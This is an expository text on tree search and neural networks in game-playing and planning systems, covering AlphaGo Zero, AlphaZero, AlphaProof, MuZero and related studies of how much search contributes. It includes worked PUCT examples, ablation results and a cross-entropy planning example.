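*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without any human games. Its training started from random weights and therefore from random play. It used no rollouts and none of AlphaGo's hand-designed inputs, such as the number of stones a move would capture. Its only inputs were the current and recent positions of the stones and the colour to move.

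A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. For a position s, it returns a list of move probabilities p and a value v. When versions were trained on the same games, merging the networks added about 600 Elo points, and a newer layer design added about 600 more.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) created AlphaZero by removing the Go-specific parts of AlphaGo Zero, as they describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. This is not true of chess, so AlphaZero does not rely on it. AlphaZero also allows for draws by having the network predict the expected outcome. The researchers used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi but trained a separate network for each game.

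AlphaGo and AlphaZero received the exact rules. The search needs them to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and score finished games. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns a model that its search uses instead of the rules.

### How search results become training targets

AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, using its own search to produce training targets for the network. In each position, the program ran 1,600 simulations guided by the current network, then turned the visit counts at the root into a probability for each move, π(a). For the first 30 moves of a game, π(a) was the move's share of the visits, and the program drew its move at random from these probabilities so that the games would differ. After that, it played the most visited move.

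When the game ends, the program labels each position with the result z from the viewpoint of the player to move. Every position thus yields one training example, made up of the position, the search probabilities π and the result z. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is smallest when the network's value v predicts the result. The second, summed over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search probabilities π.

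For example, suppose the network gives a move a prior of 5%, and the search then spends 400 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. The training target for the move is 25%, so training raises its probability in this position and, because the network generalises, in similar ones. The next search starts from the higher prior and can use its simulations to make finer distinctions between moves. Its results then become new training targets.

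AlphaZero's training repeats the policy improvement of simple rollouts many times. The search improves on the network's policy, and training stores the improved policy in the network's weights, so later searches do not have to repeat that work. The exact guarantee from simple rollouts does not apply, because the network only approximates the search results.

If the network wrongly gives a good move a very low prior, the search could keep ignoring the move, and it would never become a training target. To prevent this, the program adds random noise to the priors at the root during self-play. The noise makes up a quarter of each prior and falls mostly on a few randomly chosen moves, so a move with almost no prior can occasionally have its prior raised to several per cent. If the move turns out badly, the search gives it few visits, so the noise uses only a few simulations.

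AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. For comparison, DeepMind trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting the moves of professionals (54% against 49%), but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues concluded that the program might have learned a strategy different in kind from human play. Ladders, long capturing sequences that run across the board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

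The source of the training data also changes what a low prior means. In AlphaGo, it means that strong amateurs would rarely play the move. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, it means that earlier searches rarely favoured such a move, whatever humans would play.

### Most simulations do not finish the game

In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, a simulation usually ends with a network's estimate rather than a finished game. The program follows moves down the tree to a leaf, evaluates the new position once with the network, and passes the value v back up the path. It uses the real outcome only when the path reaches the end of the game. The games that provide results for training are played until they end or one side is clearly lost and resigns, but each move in them is chosen after a search.

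When AlphaZero runs 100,000 simulations, it averages the network's value estimates for roughly that many positions, most of them far from the end of the game. It does not play out 100,000 complete games. A value of 0.2 at the root is therefore the average of these estimates, not a record of the player winning 60% of a set of simulated games.

Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks because a network's occasional large errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions. A minimax search instead passes the best-looking value up the tree, which may be the one with the largest error. For example, suppose 100 positions are all worth 0, and the network's errors are independent and typically about 0.1. The average of the 100 estimates will be off by about 0.01, while the highest estimate will be too high by about 0.25. The argument depends on the errors being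 independent, because averaging does not remove systematic errors, as with truncated rollouts.

### The PUCT formula

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero choose the next move to simulate with versions of the same rule, PUCT. At each node the program selects the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + c × P × √N(parent) / (1 + N(move)).

Q is the move's average value and P is its prior. The visit counts and the constant c have the same roles as in UCT. AlphaGo used c = 5.

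Unlike the bonus in UCT, the one in PUCT is proportional to the prior, so among moves with the same number of visits, one with a prior of 0.2 gets twenty times the bonus of one with a prior of 0.01. The bonus is also finite for a move with no visits, so PUCT, unlike UCT, can leave most of Go's legal moves untried.

An untried move has no average, so the program has to assign it a starting value. AlphaGo Zero starts every move at 0, the value of an even position.

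### A move with a prior of 0.0001

Suppose the network gives a move a prior of 0.0001, c is 1.5, and the move's starting value is 0.05 below the average of the best move found so far. On the scale from −1 to +1, that gap corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of winning probability. Suppose also that the best move has received nearly all the simulations, so its bonus is close to zero, and that its average stays constant. In this example, the program adds no noise to the priors and starts with an empty tree.

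The search visits the unlikely move for the first time when its bonus closes the gap:

1.5 × 0.0001 × √N = 0.05.

This gives √N = 333, or N ≈ 111,000 simulations. If we include the best move's own bonus, and its prior is 0.5, the first visit comes after about 121,000 simulations.

The number of simulations before the first visit is proportional to the square of the gap and inversely proportional to the squares of c and the prior, so the result is very sensitive to these assumptions. With AlphaGo's constant of 5, the first visit would come after 10,000 simulations. With the original c and a gap of 0.10, it would come after about 444,000.

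The starting value of an untried move matters as much. If that value is 0 and AlphaGo Zero's best move is worth 0.05, the gap is the same as in the example. If the program is winning and its best move is worth 0.60, the gap is 0.60, and the search takes 16 million simulations to try the new move. If the program is losing and its best move is worth −0.10, every untried move starts with a higher value than the best one, and the search soon tries them all. A program with this starting value therefore tries unlikely moves much more readily when it is losing.

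The search visits the move in our example only if it runs enough simulations. In self-play, with 1,600 simulations per move, the program would never visit it unless the noise raised its prior. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds for those 1,600 simulations, so at the same speed the 111,000 needed for a first visit would take about 28 seconds. AlphaZero, which searched 80,000 chess positions per second in its matches, would need less than two seconds.

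### What happens after the first visit

The first visit replaces the starting value with the network's estimate of the position after the move. It also halves the bonus, from 0.05 to 0.025, because the divisor rises from 1 to 2. When the search next visits the move depends on how the estimate compares with the best move's average.

| Result of the first visit, compared with the best move | When the second visit comes |
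|---|---|
| 0.20 higher | In the next simulation |
| 0.02 lower | In the next simulation |
| 0.05 lower | After about 444,000 simulations in total |
| 0.10 lower | After about 1.8 million simulations in total |

A low prior can delay a move's first visit, but if that visit returns a good result, the prior has almost no further influence. If the move's average is then 0.20 higher than the previous best move's, its score is higher even without a bonus. The search keeps selecting the move while its average stays ahead, and these visits examine the opponent's replies.

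A second visit may reverse a good first result. Suppose the best move is worth 0.05, the first visit to the unlikely move returns 0.25, and the second, after a strong reply, returns −0.55. The average falls to −0.15, so the search stops visiting the move and would not return to it until about 16 million simulations had run. If the second estimate was wrong, the search has missed a good move because of one bad evaluation.

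Even a new move that keeps getting good results takes time to change the program's choice. When the search first visits it, the old favourite already has about 111,000 visits. The new move needs about as many to become the most visited, which brings the search to about 222,000 simulations. A program that stopped at 150,000 would still play the old move, although the new one had the higher average. AlphaGo reduced this risk much as Erica did, by searching for longer when the most visited move did not have the highest average. A choice like move 37 against Lee Sedol depends on the search reaching the move early enough and continuing to find good results for it.

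### Match results

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs in DeepMind's own tournament. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and became the first program to defeat a professional on the full board without a handicap. The table lists its main matches and those of its successors.

| Match | Result |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, 2015 | 5–0 in formal games, 3–2 in faster informal ones |
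| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master (trained first on human games) against top professionals online, 2017 | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training, against the version that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days, against AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero (3-day version), at Go | 60–40 |
| AlphaZero against Elmo, at shogi | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
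| AlphaZero against Stockfish 8, at chess | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |

The chess result attracted particular attention because conventional engines had led computer chess for decades. Stockfish 8 evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features that programmers had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It searched with alpha-beta, using many chess-specific rules for skipping or shortening unpromising lines. It examined about 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000, nearly 900 times fewer. In shogi, Elmo examined 35 million per second and AlphaZero 40,000. AlphaZero also gained more strength from extra thinking time than either opponent.

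AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips for neural networks and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, so the match did not compare the two methods with equal computing power. AlphaZero had also used 5,000 such chips to generate its training games.

In a longer test that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6 against several versions of Stockfish, up to Stockfish 9, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. If the other games were draws, AlphaZero's lead was about 50 Elo points. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a game program could be both general and strong.

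Both approaches have changed since these results. Since 2020, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network inside its alpha-beta search. The network runs fast enough on ordinary processors to preserve the search's high speed. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, uses a much larger network with a PUCT search and examines far fewer positions. Both engines use a learned evaluation, and they differ mainly in how they divide computing time between evaluating each position and searching more of them.

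### AlphaProof: search with exact rules in mathematics

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, applies the same approach outside board games. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is built around Lean, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line.

Lean provides the rules. A state consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short text command that might simplify an expression or split a goal into cases. Lean executes the tactic and returns the exact new state, or rejects it as invalid. A network with three billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs. The search selects tactics with a version of PUCT, and each simulation ends with the network's estimate, as in AlphaZero.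 An untried tactic starts at its parent's value minus a fixed penalty, so the initial gap between the two values is the same whether the proof is going well or badly.

Mathematics required several changes to the search:

- A game position has a fixed list of legal moves, but the number of possible tactics has no limit. The network therefore proposes a small sample, and the search asks for more at states that it visits often.
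- Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need a proof. At such a point the search favours the part that looks hardest, and the state's value is that of its hardest part, because one unproved part is enough to make the whole proof fail.
- AlphaProof has no opponent and does not have to commit to a step. It keeps one tree for the whole attempt and stops when it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

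AlphaProof's network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from human-written Lean proofs. For the main training, a language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but each was still a valid problem to prove or disprove. The network then learned from the proofs and disproofs the search found. As training progressed, AlphaProof needed far fewer simulations to solve the same share of problems.

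AlphaProof solved 33.2% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, using an average of two minutes per problem on one chip. With 12 hours per problem, 360 times as much computation, it solved 43.7%. For harder problems, Hubert and colleagues had the system generate many variants of each problem and train on them before trying again. This raised the share solved to 58.3% and took 500 chip-days per problem.

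At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Experts had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each solution took two to three days, much longer than contestants have. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that solved the geometry problem, together scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

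If AlphaZero's network misjudges a position in chess or Go, the program may play a losing move, and the search won't reveal the mistake. A similar error in AlphaProof may waste time or cause the search to miss a proof, but Lean independently checks every finished proof. A mathematician can therefore accept a strange-looking step in a checked proof without trusting the network that suggested it.

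## How much the search adds to what the network already knows

In a program that combines a network with a search, the network may already rank the chosen move first, so that the search only confirms it, or the search may overturn the network's ranking. The search can be said to have found the move only in the second case. Researchers have measured how much each part contributes by switching the search off. They have also looked inside the networks for computations that resemble a search.

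### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament as a separate player. It evaluated each position once and played the move with the highest prior probability. The other programs had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
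| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The search added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Nobody could check that figure by playing the games, but the gap is clearly very large.

The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. A good network can therefore find many strong moves with one evaluation per position. The full program's advantage must come from positions where the search and the network favor different moves, and a rating does not show which positions those are.

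### Chess without search

Chess programs show a smaller gap. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. They tested each network in two versions. One played the move with the highest prior. The other evaluated the position after every legal move and played the move with the best result, which amounts to a search one move deep.

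| Program | Highest prior | Best value after one move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Running 400 simulations added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela, compared with using the prior alone. Looking one move ahead supplied between a fifth and a third of that gain. A better network can replace some search, since Leela with one move of look-ahead came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

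In the paper's main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess well without searching. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning probability of every legal move in every position, at 50 milliseconds per move, which produced about 15 billion examples. The network, a transformer like those used in language models, learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. It scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The largest version had 270 million weights.

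This network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations (95.6%). Memorization does not explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons: people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In the tournament, the network rated 412 points below Stockfish at the setting that had produced its training data, so it had learned much, but not all, of what the search computed.

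The network also needed some help from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. In clearly won positions, many moves have a winning probability near 100%, and the network could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Stockfish chose among them.

Later networks reached the same strength with less computation. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, adapted the transformer to the geometry of the chessboard. Their largest network had a rating of 2,347 when it played the move with the highest prior. This was slightly above the rating of the network of Ruoss and colleagues, and it took about 30 times less computation per move. Looking one move ahead raised the rating to 2,385. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also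 trains a chess network to play without search, with Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

A network can correctly judge some positions that a deep search misjudges. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. Their network gives the only drawing move a prior of 92.8% and puts the probability of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and rated its own advantage at +7, when +3 already corresponds to a winning probability of about 99%. Its rating stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers chose this position to illustrate their network's strengths, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But since a network can rank the drawing move first without any search, it would be a mistake to credit the search for Leela's choice.

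### Search during training and search at the moment of choice

All these networks learned from searches. AlphaGo Zero learned its priors from the visit counts of its own earlier searches, and Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to imitate Stockfish. Monroe and Chalmers trained theirs on games played by a program that examined 600 positions per move. Switching off the search during play doesn't remove what the network learned from these earlier searches.

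Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied the two uses of search separately. They tested MuZero, which searches with a learned model, on eight tasks, including 9 by 9 Go, video games, control of simulated bodies, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them.

In full MuZero, the search supplies the policy's training targets, chooses moves during training, and chooses moves in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on separately. When the search did not supply the targets, the program computed them by looking only one step ahead. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is that of full MuZero.

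| Search supplies training targets | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, which gave the network better targets and led the program into better positions to learn from. Search in the final test added only about ten points to the median.

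The benefit of search varied widely between tasks around the median. Searching during the test helped a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but helped little in most of the others. The Go result is consistent with the large gap between AlphaGo Zero and its network alone. But for a program that plays a video game, "the search found it" will often be a false explanation of a move, even though the program searched before every move.

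More search did not reliably help. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations at test time to 625, well above the number used in training, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below that of full MuZero. They suggest that errors in the learned model may build up over long simulations. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator brought a median gain of only about two points.

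In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues tested how much the search depends on the prior by replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Scores collapsed, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, evaluating each of the five possible actions once and taking the best was much worse than following the prior. This is probably because the network's value estimates are least accurate after actions that its policy rarely takes, since training seldom visits those positions. A board game program can have the same problem when its search examines a move with a very low prior, because the first evaluation of that move may be one of the network's least reliable.

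### Look-ahead inside the network

A network trained on search results could store them as a large collection of patterns. It could also learn to work out later moves within a single evaluation. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. This network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

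Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a much smaller network does not. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though the rook doesn't move there until the third move.

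They tested this with a method called activation patching, which has four steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the correct first move.
2. Change a detail of the position, for example by removing a pawn, so that this move is no longer good. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that had little effect on the smaller network, to avoid obvious differences.
3. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
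4. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones, and see how far the probability of the correct move falls.

They measured the fall in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Patching the destination square of the third move in the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the destinations of the first and third moves. Patching it lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

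Jenner and colleagues then traced how information about the third move reaches the first. A transformer passes information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in the twelfth layer often connects the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. The researchers set only this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move then fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 is equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%.

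Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving its destination square through the heads that follow rook moves. Blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

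Researchers also trained a simple formula, called a probe, to read the destination of the third move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights, so most of the information must come from what Leela's network has learned.

These results are good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose some of its present ones. However, Jenner and colleagues do not describe the full algorithm, and because they studied only one line of play per puzzle, they do not claim that the network compares alternatives as a search does. Their puzzles are also unusually difficult, and the network may rely on simpler rules in other positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

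*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, May 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. Patching the destination of the fifth move also affected the choice of the first, though how much varied a lot with the type of puzzle. For the seventh move the effect was small, and a probe could read the move's destination only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz concludes that seven moves, four by the player and three replies, is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

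Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares different lines. He selected about 600 puzzles in which it gave two first moves similar probabilities. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the network weighed the two lines against each other. The effects were modest, and the detailed results came from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz says he cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

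### Planning in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a cleaner case, because researchers have found planning in a network that never learned from a search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which repeats its internal computation several times before each action. It learned by trial and error, without tree search or a simulator to plan with. It solved a larger share of puzzles when given extra computation before its first action.

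Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave studied a network of this kind in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). The network often made redundant movements at the start of a puzzle, and made fewer when given extra computation first. They interpret the movements as a way of gaining time to compute.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues used probes to read from the agent's activations which way it would later step onto a square and which way it would push a box. These plans developed over the repeated computation, and when the researchers altered them, the agent's behaviour changed to match. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

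A move's high prior can therefore reflect consequences that the network computed for the current position. Attributing such a move to intuition would be as misleading as attributing it to the tree search. The network's internal look-ahead is much harder to inspect than the tree search because it leaves no record of positions and visit counts.

### Language models that search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built both forms of search around one model. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion weights on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. The model outputs the legal moves in a given position, with an estimated winning probability for each, and can also output the position that results from a given move.

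In external search, a separate program runs MCTS and selects moves with PUCT. The model supplies the priors and values. It also replaces the rules of the game by generating the legal moves and next positions, and it can get these wrong. If its output is in the wrong format, the program gives that position a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it, but this check would not catch a wrong position in the correct format. Schultz and colleagues report grandmaster-level chess while considering only about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision.

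In internal search, the model writes out the search tree as text before it gives its move. Schultz and colleagues trained it on trees up to three moves deep, built from the moves that chess engines such as Stockfish rated best in each position. The prompt sets the depth of the tree and the number of moves to consider at each point. The model writes down the moves, the resulting positions and their values, and passes the values back up the tree by the minimax rule. No outside program controls the process. The model plays better when the tree is larger.

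The same model can choose a move with or without a search tree, which allows a comparison. In one chess position from the paper, the model without search gives the highest value to a move to d6. With internal search, it chooses a capture on g6, the only winning move. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the extra computation.

### A test for a single move

Anyone with access to a program like AlphaGo Zero can make a similar comparison for one of its moves. The search tree already stores most of the figures, so the test needs only a few steps:

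1. Turn off any random noise in the priors and start with an empty tree, so that earlier searches do not affect the result.
2. Record the network's prior for each move in the position.
3. For the chosen move and its main rivals, record the network's value of the position after the move. Reverse the sign, because it is then the opponent's turn.
4. Run the search for as long as in the game, and record the final visit counts and average values.

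The table gives four invented results, with values on a scale from −1 to +1. In each row, the program plays the move shown. The main alternative to that move starts at 0.10 and ends near there, except in the last row, where it falls to −0.30.

| Prior of the chosen move | Network's value after the move | Final average in the search | Where the choice came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.16 | The network already preferred the move, and the search confirmed it |
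| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 | The prior was low, but the network's value was high as soon as the search tried the move |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 | The search found support for the move in later positions |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | The search found a problem with the rival |

"The search found it" is fully accurate only in the third row. In the second, the search had to try the move, but looking one step ahead was enough to recognise it as good. In the fourth, the search found a refutation of another move, as it did for move A in the earlier example, and the chosen move was the best of those left.

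Repeating the search with different numbers of simulations also shows how much search it takes to prefer the move. A lead after 50 simulations means a short search is enough, while a lead that appears only after 50,000 means the choice depends on a long one. Programs that run simulations in parallel can give different results each time, so a close decision needs several runs.

The test shows where a preference came from, but not whether the move is good. A move can have a high average because the network overrates positions deeper in the tree. A high prior also doesn't explain how the network came to prefer the move. Running the same test on earlier versions of the network, if they are available, can help explain this. If an early version gives the move a low prior but its search still chooses it, the later network probably learned the preference from earlier searches.

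## Planning with a model that was learned

AlphaZero and AlphaProof search with exact rules, so the states in their trees are correct and only the evaluations of those states can be wrong. A planner that controls a robot arm or plays a video game has no such rules, so it needs a learned model, a neural network that predicts what follows an action. These predictions are sometimes wrong, and the search may then choose an action because of a predicted outcome that could never happen.

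### MuZero's three functions

DeepMind's MuZero learns its model from its own play. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the model into three functions:

- The representation function turns the latest observations, such as a Go board or the last few screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
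- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward, such as points scored.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a prior for each action and a value.

At each decision, MuZero uses the representation function once, to produce the root of the tree. The dynamics function then replaces the game's rules. The search chooses branches with a version of PUCT, as AlphaZero does, but it also counts rewards that arrive before the end of the game. Suppose a simulation goes two steps deep, the predicted rewards are 0 and 10, and the value at the leaf is 50. With a discount of 0.997 per step, the simulation is worth 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50, or about 59.7.

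To train, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, encodes the first observation, and feeds the actions it took through the dynamics function for five steps. At each step, it trains the priors and the value much as AlphaGo Zero does, and trains the predicted reward to match the real one.

Training never compares the hidden state with the real state, so a hidden state doesn't need to contain a picture of the board or screen. Two situations that look different can have the same hidden state if they lead to the same rewards, values and good actions. This saves effort, because a model that had to predict every pixel would use much of its capacity on scenery that doesn't affect the choice. It also means that nobody can read an imagined future directly from MuZero's tree, the way they can read a line of moves and positions from AlphaZero's.

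MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go without knowing the rules. It also beat the best earlier program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, it played as well as a search with a perfect model, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, more search helped only a little, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate for Atari than for Go.

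### How accurate the model is away from familiar play

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts reward in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a simulated spacecraft, and play the Atari game Breakout. They then fed sequences of actions through the learned model and compared the total reward it predicted with the total from the real task.

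The predictions were nearly perfect for one or two steps. The error grew with the number of steps, even for actions the agent would choose. It also grew as the sequence became less typical of the agent's play, because the training data had few examples of what such actions lead to. Models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, at least in the pole and landing tasks. If a model's predictions don't show that a policy is better, the search has no basis for choosing it.

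He and colleagues also tested how well a search could plan with the model. They replaced the value network with rollouts inside the model to isolate the model's contribution. When they also replaced the learned prior with equal probabilities for all actions, the search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. With the learned prior, planning improved on the policy in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout. A search with the exact simulator did much better in the pole and landing tasks, so errors in the model limited the planner's performance.

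In MuZero, the prior therefore keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate, in addition to saving simulations as it does in AlphaZero. When MuZero's search favours a surprising move with a very low prior, both the predicted states after that move and their values come from the region where the model has had the least training. AlphaZero's search would at least use the correct positions after such a move.

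Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained an extra network to turn the hidden states back into pictures. They used 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row) and three Atari games. The board positions were still clear after a few imagined steps but blurred by 20. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. Some of the blur may come from the extra network, which could not draw the ball in Breakout even before any steps had been imagined.

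The trees also contained impossible events. In one Gomoku search, MuZero's tree included a stone placed on an occupied point and further moves after Black had already won. These errors did little harm here because the values still favoured Black. In a larger sample of Gomoku games, the predicted values remained accurate for about ten simulated steps past the end of the game.

Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well despite such errors partly because its search averages many values. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so the average over many steps was much closer to the truth than a single value. In Pong, the errors tended to be in the same direction, so averaging made no significant difference. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, but thousands of simulations made it worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Hamrick and colleagues also found that large searches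 could lower MuZero's score. The agents in both MuZero accuracy studies were much smaller than DeepMind's best, so search may start to hurt at a different point in stronger systems.

### Planning over continuous actions

MuZero chooses from a short list of actions. A robot can turn each motor by any amount, so there is no list, and a tree with a branch for every possible action is out of the question. A common alternative is the cross-entropy method, which compares whole sequences of actions. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) describes the procedure:

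1. Draw many random action sequences from a probability distribution, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and spread for each step.
2. Run each sequence through the learned model and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the best few sequences, and fit a new distribution to them.
4. Repeat the first three steps several times.
5. Execute only the first action of the resulting sequence, observe what really happens, and plan again from there.

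Engineers call the last step model predictive control.

For example, a cart on a rail stands still at position 0 and should be standing still at position 2 after two steps. At each step, the action is added to the cart's speed, and the cart then moves by its new speed. The penalty is the final distance from position 2 plus the final speed, ignoring its direction. The planner starts with a mean of 0 and a spread of 2 for both actions and draws six two-action sequences.

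| First action | Second action | Final position | Final speed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 6 |

The planner keeps the top three. Their average first action is 2 and their average second action is −1.67, so these become the new means. The spreads shrink to 0.82 and 0.94. The sequence made of the two means has a penalty of 0.67, lower than any of the six samples. Further rounds move the means towards the perfect plan of speeding up by 2 and then braking by 2.

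The planner now executes the first action. Suppose the wheels slip and the cart reaches a speed of only 1.8 and a position of 1.8. If the planner kept to the old plan and braked by 2, the cart would end up at position 1.6, rolling backwards. A new plan from the real position brakes by 1.6 and then by 0.2, which brings the cart to rest at 2. Replanning corrects errors after they occur, but it can't undo an action that has tipped the cart over.

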